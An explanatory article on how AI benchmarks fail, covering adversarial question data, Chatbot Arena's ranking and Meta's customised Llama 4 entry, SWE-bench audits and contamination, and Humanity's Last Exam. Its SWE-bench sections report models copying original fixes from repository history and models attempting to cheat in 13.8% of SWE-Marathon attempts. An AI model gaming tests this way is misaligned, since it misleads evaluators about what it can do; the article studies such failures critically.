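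When a model improves on an adversarial test after adversarial training, it may only have learned that style of attack. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) trained models on AddSent, a version of SQuAD with a distracting sentence added to each passage. They found that a mix of 80% ordinary and 20% adversarial data worked best. A model with 14 million parameters lost some ordinary accuracy in learning to resist the distractions, but one with 110 million improved on both. Their best method reached 89.9% exact answers on AddSent and 90.7% on SQuAD, which nearly closes the gap for this attack. Attacks from a person who can choose any question are less predictable.

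Adversarial training can help less on new examples, even when they are of the same type. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used a language model to edit inference examples so that the correct label changed. For edits that turned a neutral sentence into a contradiction, adversarial training cut the error rate from 28.6% to 15.8% on the original set, but only from 25.8% to 18.8% on a new one.

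### Language models as question writers

A language model can write far more questions than crowd workers can. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) trained one on SQuAD and the *Beat the AI* questions, then used it to write new questions about Wikipedia passages. Adding the filtered synthetic questions to the human-written training data improved scores on nine of the 12 MRQA datasets. Crowd workers fooled the resulting model on 8.8% of attempts, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without synthetic questions.

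The synthetic questions were a poor substitute for human-written ones. On the *Beat the AI* questions written against BERT, a model trained only on synthetic questions scored 44.1, while one trained on SQuAD and human-written adversarial questions scored 65.3. The generator also produced valid questions more often when trained on both ordinary and adversarial examples (28 of 30 sampled questions) than on adversarial examples alone (23 of 30).

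More recent systems use no human writers. One language model, the challenger, writes questions that are difficult for another, the solver. The solver trains on them, and the cycle repeats. In R-Zero, a 2025 system, the solver attempts each question several times. The system keeps the question if 30% to 80% of the attempts give the most common answer, on the theory that such questions are difficult but not impossible for the solver.

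Badly posed questions also produce scattered answers, so this filter can keep them as if they were difficult. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) found that by the fifth round only 27.64% of the questions R-Zero kept were valid, and that the filter had lowered that share. The researchers then compared two training sets of 1,273 questions, which had the same 766 valid questions in common. The other 507 were invalid in one set. In the other set, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them while trying to keep their difficulty the same. The comparison indicated that invalid questions contribute to the solver's decline.

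*SPICE* (2025) gives the challenger a document to base its questions on and hides it from the solver. The document is an outside source of information, so the system depends less on the information already in the models.

Machine challengers can also repeat themselves, as human writers do. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that their questions can look varied while increasingly relying on the same few underlying patterns. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the challenger when several different solvers disagree about the answer, so it cannot succeed just by exploiting one solver's quirks. This method raised average scores on competition mathematics by 1.34 points.

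## Chatbot Arena and LiveBench

A benchmark can get new questions without anyone trying to make a model fail. Chatbot Arena gets them from the public, who ask whatever they like and vote on the answers. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench draw on recent competitions and publications, so models trained earlier cannot have seen the questions. Both approaches make a test hard to memorise, but developers can still optimise for the ranking, as at least one has done on Chatbot Arena.

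### How votes become a ranking

LMSYS, a research organisation, opened Chatbot Arena in 2023. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the method and announces the release of 100,000 of these votes.

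Counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that it beats model j with probability

πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose model A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, B wins 80 of 120 against C, and A is never compared with C. The first result makes A three times as strong as B, and the second makes B twice as strong as C. If C's strength is 1, B's is 2 and A's is 6, so A should win 6 out of 7 votes against C, or about 86%. If A and C were then compared and A won only 70% of the votes, no set of strengths would fit all three results exactly, and the program would choose the strengths that make the three results together most likely.

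Arena publishes the strengths on a logarithmic scale borrowed from chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On this scale A is 191 points above B, and B is 120 points above C. A lead of 10 points means winning about 51.4% of votes. The scale has no maximum, so the ranking cannot saturate as a fixed set of questions does, but the best models can still be too close together to rank.

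Inferring model A's strength against model C from their results against model B makes sense only if visitors keep asking similar questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) simulated what happens when the questions change. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. In their simulation, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one type of task but only 20% of the time on another. When D was removed before visitors switched to the second type, the four models ended up in a different order than when D stayed.

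The share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had practically stopped appearing in votes, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The simulation shows that changing prompts and dropping models can together distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much they distorted Arena's.

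Visitors' standards changed too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes comparing pairs of unchanged models. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But when visitors picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the start. Rising expectations therefore do little harm to a ranking based on comparisons, but they would slowly lower a model's score if visitors graded each answer by itself.

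### Questions newer than the model

*LiveBench* (2024) introduced a test with questions based on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and datasets, plus harder versions of older benchmarks. Every question has an objective answer, so a program can mark it without human voters or a language model as judge. According to *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), the organisers replace about a sixth of the questions every month, which renews the whole test in about six months. *LiveCodeBench* (2024), which keeps adding new programming problems, reports signs of contamination in existing models and possible overfitting to HumanEval, an older set of short programming problems.

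A model cannot have memorised the answer to a question written after its training ended, but how much this helps depends on the dates. Suppose a model's training data ends on 30 June, LiveBench's organisers replace a sixth of the questions at the start of each month, and someone tests the model in mid-September. The questions added in July, August and September are new to the model, but they make up only half of the test. The other half may be in its training data, because LiveBench's creators released their questions publicly. The LiveBench paper's title accordingly calls the test "contamination-limited", while the LiveCodeBench paper's title describes its evaluation as "contamination free".

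Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's statement of when a model's training ended. A new question may also resemble an old one. If a competition reuses an idea with different numbers, a model that has memorised the earlier solution has an advantage.

A developer can prepare for the test even when its questions are entirely original. The types of task stay largely the same from month to month, so the developer can train on similar questions, as with LeaseTest.

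LiveBench scores from different months are also hard to compare, as are scores from different Dynabench rounds. LiveBench's questions are meant to become harder over time, so a model that scores 60% in the autumn may be better than one that scored 60% in the spring.

### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta released the Llama 4 family of models. In its launch announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. This score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But Meta had released a different version to the public.

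LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental model. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd.

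Meta had not clearly broken a rule. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, published by heise online, notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. When asked by the press, Meta said that it experimented with many versions.

The fall from second place to 32nd suggests that customisation won a lot of votes. It is unclear how many of them came from length or emoticons, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. The operators already had reason to suspect that style influenced votes, and in 2024 they had added a ranking that adjusts for the length and formatting of answers.

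Fresh questions did not prevent this, because Meta did not need to know what visitors would ask if it knew what kind of answer they liked. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with visitors' approval as the measure and useful answers as the goal.

### The best of many variants

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 anonymous variants on the main leaderboard before the launch of Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had tested ten on the main leaderboard. Developers could see how each variant scored and publish only the best. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

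Publishing the best score inflates it even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose two equal variants get measured scores X and Y, each of which is the same true score plus a chance error. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them:

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2.

The first term equals the true score on average. The second is never negative and is zero only when the two scores are identical, so the better score is too high on average. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average excess is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. The excess grows more and more slowly as the number of variants increases, reaching 1.54σ for ten, about 2σ for 27 and 2.25σ for 50.

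σ falls as the number of votes grows. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, the winning share has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 votes. Each percentage point corresponds to about seven points on Arena's scale, so σ is about 11. With 3,000 votes it is about 6. The table shows the resulting excess, ignoring ties and any uncertainty about the opponents' strengths.

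| Equal variants tested | Average excess, 1,000 votes each | Average excess, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues report larger effects from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They report about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text and about 100 points for ten in their summary of findings. If scores are normally distributed, these figures would require standard deviations of about 27 and 65 points. Sampling error after 1,000 votes is much smaller than that, so the variants would also have to differ in how much visitors actually like them.

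Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and added that the effect shrinks as new votes come in. If the first 1,000 votes make a score 22 points too high and the next 1,000 are unbiased, the combined score is about 11 points too high. After 10,000 votes in total, it is about two points too high.

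The researchers also tried this on the real site by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the better of two scores.

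Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, so visitors probably did prefer one version, and new votes would not erase its advantage. Arena considers private testing a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. Everyone gains from the release of a variant that wins by giving more accurate answers, but a variant can also win by being chattier, and more votes would still confirm its high score.

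### Training on Arena data

Private testing also gives developers data, because a developer that runs its own model sees every prompt that visitors send to it. Testing more variants therefore brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Developers whose models run on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data from their own models' battles.

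Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. They estimate that fully open-source models received another 8.8%, which brings the total for open models to 38.6%. Arena accused the study of undercounting open models, but it compared only the 8.8% with its own figure of 40.9%, which is close to the study's total.

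Old prompts are useful preparation because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. The prompts are also unevenly spread across topics. One published sample of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, using the same amount of training but different shares of Arena data. They compared the copies' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena visitors, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. They also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

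| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Against the same opponent, that increase is worth about 200 points on Arena's scale. MMLU scores fell slightly, so the gain did not extend to academic knowledge. The model may still have learned something useful, because a multiple-choice test does not measure how well it answers ordinary requests.

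Arena rejected the 112% gain as evidence about its leaderboard because ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and no human voters. The researchers had pointed out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, particularly if ArenaHard's judge rewards different qualities in its answers than the public does. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps a model with Arena's kind of prompt, but the gain in human votes could be much smaller.

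### What the operators changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant and to cap the number a developer could test at once, for example at three. Arena did neither. It replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025. Arena also argued that larger companies tested more models because they made more.

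Chatbot Arena promised to identify retired models more clearly. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until visitors had cast 2,000 new votes after the release. If 1,000 earlier votes had made the score 22 points too high, adding 2,000 unbiased votes would reduce the excess to about 7 points.

Arena's rules as of late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several variants privately and withdraw them. Once Arena starts testing a public model, however, it will finish the test and publish the score. A score that includes votes from before the model's release stays preliminary until the model has enough new votes. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

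Another rule addresses what happened with Llama 4. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. The April version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let developers choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that can change a model's style. The October version no longer mentions this option.

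### The leaderboards at the end of 2026

The best models are now hard to separate on Arena's main leaderboard. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, gives the standings for 23 to 29 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1501. With a 26-point lead, the first model would beat the tenth in about 54% of votes. Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1520 points, and its confidence interval overlapped with the leader's. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was still seventh.

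This is close to stagnation, although not all the leading models are tied. Argon's interval, for instance, lies entirely above Claude Opus 4.7's. Arena now shows the best and worst rank each model could plausibly have, which makes ties easier to see. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis that found that removing a handful of votes can change which model comes first.

The leaderboard for building web pages separated the models better. The leader had 1822 points and the tenth-ranked model had 1745, so the leader would win about 61% of votes between them. Visitors may find it easier to agree that a web page doesn't work than to agree on which of two competent pieces of prose is better.

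LiveBench had also grown by May 2026, when *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* counted 58 models and 21 datasets on its leaderboard. The datasets covered seven categories, up from the original six.

Arena has been adding other sources of evidence. Since May 2026 it has counted votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry calculation to estimate its effect and remove it from the scores. In June it launched a separate leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. This leaderboard relies partly on what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the model to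 try again.

Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records that in July the site began to rank models with reward models, which learn from millions of past votes to predict what visitors will prefer. This needs no new voters, but a reward model can learn visitors' taste for long answers and emoticons. Arena also has a commercial interest in such products. It sells evaluation services built on the same votes as its public ranking, according to Sacra's investment research note *Arena owns model feedback loop*.

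## SWE-bench and the coding benchmarks OpenAI stopped recommending

Programming looks like an ideal subject for a benchmark because anyone can check a program by running it, whereas Chatbot Arena depends on voters' taste. In 2023, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software. Two later versions became standard measures of AI coding ability, but OpenAI stopped recommending both within a five-month span in 2026.

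### How a task works

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 GitHub issues, which are bug reports and feature requests, from 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, a programmer had submitted a fix along with tests that check whether the software now behaves as it should.

The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. Without seeing the tests, it must produce a patch, or set of changes to the code, that passes all of them. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, some of the tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they show whether the patch solves the issue. Others passed both before and after, so they show whether the patch has broken anything else.

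One of the fairer tasks comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. The reported bug is that a function crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test checks that the function handles that expression correctly, so any working fix will pass.

Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model search files, edit them and run commands. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the tasks, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

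### The Verified subset

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks dangerous capabilities. A test that underestimates a model is risky for that purpose, and OpenAI found that some tasks were almost impossible to pass. In one, a user of the library scikit-learn complained that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The project's programmers had decided to phase out the setting and display a warning, and the hidden test required the exact wording of that warning, which they had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

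OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators and 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers read each task, and a serious complaint from any of them was enough to remove it. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid fixes and 38.3% for vague descriptions. Altogether, the screening removed 68.3%. In August 2024, OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified and published all the developers' judgements.

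GPT-4o's best score with an open-source scaffold was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Part of the increase came from easier tasks. The developers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer over an hour, compared with under 10% of the Verified tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests the screening removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

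### The audit of February 2026

Companies soon quoted Verified scores in almost every major model launch. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, but it had risen only six points in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or flaws in the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82).

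Some press reports, such as The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, wrongly applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. The audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are likely to be concentrated. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of Verified. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. The audit could also easily miss tests that accept bad patches, since models rarely fail them.

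In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct patch does not need. One task was to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The original fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly but has no function of that name fails, because the test file stops with an error when it cannot find the function.

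In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. For example, one SymPy programmer had fixed three issues at once, and the tests covered all three, but models were given only one. They often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

These faults lower the highest score a system can fairly reach, as wrong answer keys would in LeaseTest. If no system could fairly pass the 82 tasks, one that solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best score was less than three points below that, so Verified may have been close to saturation even though a fifth of its tasks seemed left to solve.

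### Fixes recalled from memory

A model that has memorised the original fix can pass even an unfair test. For example, a model trained on Pylint's later code may remember the function name `get_annotation`, which someone who has never seen the repair would have no particular reason to choose.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task's hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly request. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and it included the parameter in its solution.

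To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every Verified task. GPT-5 had the answers and could vary its approach over 15 turns. Another model rated how much each reply revealed about the task, and for the most serious cases a further check confirmed that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

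- GPT-5.2 received part of an issue's title and named the right file and function, along with the exact condition that the fix had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted the four lines that a fix had removed, and the programmer's comment above them, word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and produced the description and the complete fix, including line numbers.

The Gemini case is the strongest evidence, because the prompt contained nothing from which the model could have worked out its answer. Together, the examples are convincing evidence that all three models had trained on at least some of the fixes, but they do not show how many points this added to the models' scores. OpenAI published a few selected examples, not the share of tasks that each model could recall. It also reported that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but gave no figures.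 The evidence it released therefore does not fully support its conclusion that higher Verified scores no longer reflected meaningful progress.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Of these, 731 are public. Scale keeps another 858, from other open-source projects, private so that it can check for overfitting later. The last 276 come from private code that Scale obtained from start-ups.

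To discourage contamination, Deng and colleagues chose open-source projects with copyleft licences, which generally require people who distribute software built on the code to share it on the same terms. They expected companies to leave such code out of their training data. But the code is public, so web crawlers can still collect it. OpenAI's February check found some contamination in Pro too, although it was rarer and no model reproduced a complete fix.

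Pro's tasks are also larger. The average fix changes 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need only one or two changed lines.

Verified's creators had discarded vague tasks, but Scale's staff rewrote them, adding a list of requirements and, where relevant, the names that the tests expect. One task asks the model to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, look up missing details in Google Books. The added requirements specify the name of the new function and the format of a web address. When Deng and colleagues removed the added requirements and names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternative solutions, though the additions may also make the work itself easier by telling the model what to build.

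### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

OpenAI later reported that the best models' scores on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the two scores came from very different conditions. GPT-5 got the first at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 50 steps and $2 per task. Claude Fable 5 got the second on Anthropic's own scaffold, according to Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*, a site that tracks these scores.

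| Test | When | Model and conditions | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | August 2024 | GPT-4o, best open-source scaffold | 16.0 |
| Verified | August 2024 | GPT-4o, best open-source scaffold | 33.2 |
| Verified | About August 2025 | Best reported | 74.9 |
| Verified | February 2026 | Best reported | 80.9 |
| Pro, public | Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 (medium), capped | 23.3 |
| Pro, public | Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 (high), capped | 25.9 |
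| Pro, public | Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 (high), higher limits | 41.8 |
| Pro, public | June 2026 | GPT-5.4, best on Scale's leaderboard | 59.1 |
| Pro, public | By July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's scaffold | 80.3 |
| Pro, public | October 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, best on Scale's leaderboard | 61.5 |

Raising the limits alone added about 16 points to GPT-5's score, so the set-up may account for a substantial part of the 57-point rise. On Scale's own leaderboard, the best uncapped score rose from 43.6% in autumn 2025 to 59.1% in June 2026. That comparison is also imperfect, because Scale ran the newer models with a different scaffold.

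Models scored lower on the start-ups' private code. Under the same caps, GPT-5 (medium) scored 23.3% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Contamination of the public tasks could explain the gap, but the private code could also be harder, since Scale had not matched the two sets for difficulty, unlike with GSM8K and GSM1k.

### The July retraction

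On 8 July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter checked the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks twice. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so any broken tasks among them would raise the total.

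Many of the faults also appeared in Verified, including overly strict tests and descriptions that left out what the tests required. Some descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library in which the description specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

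Other tests were too lenient and passed incomplete work, which helps explain how a model could score 80.3% on a benchmark with so many faults. That score means the model solved about 587 tasks. By the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the tasks it solved were broken. The same review found overly lenient tests in only about 30 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 26 other broken tasks in some other way, perhaps by following the conventions of the surrounding code, by luck or by remembering the original fix.

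### Independent checks and Scale's response

Outside critics had raised these problems months earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* was posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended Pro in February. It described a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random Pro tasks that found many lenient tests. One task was to let invited users register for a website without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another contained a test written while the software had a bug, so a correct patch would fail. A commenter who later audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

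Several groups also found that models could cheat on Pro, because its standard set-up gave them access to the repository's history, a record of every code change that included the original fixes. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from this history. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, patched its own copy of the benchmark to remove this access, as it describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Models can copy the fixes without having memorised them, so building the benchmark from newly written code would not prevent this kind of leak.

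Scale conceded part of the problem from the start, when Deng and colleagues listed the reliance on each project's own tests as a limitation because correct solutions can fail them. In February 2026, before either of OpenAI's audits appeared, the company removed outdated tests, including some that only worked in 2025, according to the notes in the benchmark's code repository, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*.

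In late October 2026, Scale's leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, still described Pro as a rigorous evaluation and did not mention OpenAI's audit. This may reflect neglect of the page as much as disagreement with the audit, since the introduction still gave the top score as about 23%, while the table below it showed a top score of 61.5%. The LessWrong commenter reported raising the unsolvable tasks in the benchmark's repository and getting no reply.

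### OpenAI's interest in the result

OpenAI sells coding models, so it gains if customers stop trusting a test on which its competitors do well. The Decoder raised this possibility in February, noting that contamination can make rivals' models look better than they are. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) quotes critics in China who complained more bluntly in July that OpenAI had just fallen behind xAI's Grok 4.5 and was rewriting the exam because it could not bear to lose.

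OpenAI did have something to gain. In the Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI's Codex coding tool with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. Replacing Pro with a test called DeepSWE raised Codex's overall result from 65 to 76, moving it past Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73, and to within a point of Claude Code with Fable 5.

The faults are real, however. The LessWrong post described them four months before the retraction, Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark weeks earlier, and anyone can check the published examples against the public code. OpenAI also listed its own GPT-5.2 among the contaminated models. OpenAI may still have had a commercial motive for the timing, but the faults alone were a good reason to withdraw the recommendation.

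A more serious concern is that the February audit started from tasks that an OpenAI model failed, a method better at finding tests that treat OpenAI's models unfairly than tests that favour them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish a verdict on every task in Pro, although it had released all its annotations in 2024. Those verdicts would let others recalculate every model's score without the broken tasks.

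### Newer tasks and what companies report now

SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench apply LiveCodeBench's approach to software repair by continually collecting tasks from recent GitHub issues. SWE-rebench automated the process and gathered more than 21,000 Python tasks, enough to train models as well as test them. It compared models' results on fresh tasks with their Verified scores and concluded that contamination may have inflated some of the Verified scores. But the fresh tasks may simply be harder, as the new ImageNet photographs were, if they were screened less carefully than Verified's.

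New issues also come with the same kind of tests as old ones, written to check one particular fix. OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write tasks specifically for evaluation. This is slow and expensive, particularly for long tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has only 20 tasks, and a model processes an average of 27 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. The best models solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. With so few tasks, a score of 30% has a standard error of about 10 points, so the benchmark can show that models struggle with very long projects but can't reliably rank models with similar scores. *SWE-Marathon* also reports that models tried to cheat in 13.8% of attempts, even after its tests were reviewed for loopholes.

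The older benchmarks remain in use. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, labels that benchmark "Flawed" but still runs 484 of its tasks, with the later project history removed. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August report on a model for scientific work, includes SWE-bench Pro and a version of SWE-bench in nine other programming languages. The model's developers modified Pro so that the model could not look up the fixes.

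Large companies report Pro scores with warnings. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it added a note to the model's Pro score about evidence of memorisation. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it disclosed that its checks had flagged some problems in Verified, Pro and the multilingual version.

Companies are also reporting more results from their own tests. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed neither the tasks nor any competitor's score. Cursor, which makes a code editor, promoted its Composer 2.5 model with results from its own benchmark, CursorBench. Private tasks are less likely to leak into training data, but customers have to take the company's word that the tests are fair.

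Ganhotra proposes that anyone publishing a coding score, on a public or internal benchmark, say how people checked the tasks, which unstated details the tests require and what the developer did about leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the developer should report a separate score for it. For a private benchmark, readers would still have to trust the company unless an outside auditor could see the tasks.

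## Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI

People wrote the problems in Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI specifically to test AI systems, whereas SWE-bench took its tasks and tests from existing software projects. The writers hoped the problems would stay difficult as models improved. Humanity's Last Exam admitted only questions that leading models got wrong. FrontierMath keeps advanced mathematics problems private. ARC-AGI uses unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge.

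### Screening questions with models

By the end of 2024, the best models scored over 90% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI asked academics around the world for harder questions and released the resulting test in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions on over 100 subjects from nearly 1,000 contributors. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and the chance to co-author the paper.

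Each question had to pass four steps:

1. A contributor submits a question with a short, checkable answer and a written solution.
2. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 try to answer it, along with two more OpenAI models if the question has no image. All of them must fail. On a multiple-choice question, one model may succeed, since it could have guessed.
3. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees suggest improvements.
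4. The organisers and a second group of reviewers choose the final questions.

Humanity's Last Exam logged over 70,000 attempts to write questions that the models could not answer, and about 13,000 succeeded. The organisers published 2,500 questions and kept others private to check later whether developers had overfitted to the public ones.

When Humanity's Last Exam was released, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. The best result was 13.4%, by o3-mini on the questions without images. These scores are low partly by design, because the organisers had removed questions that models could answer, so they are a poor measure of how many expert questions o1 could have answered in general. Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, and they were nearly right. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the best score on 12 February 2026 was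 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

### Why screening collects wrong answer keys

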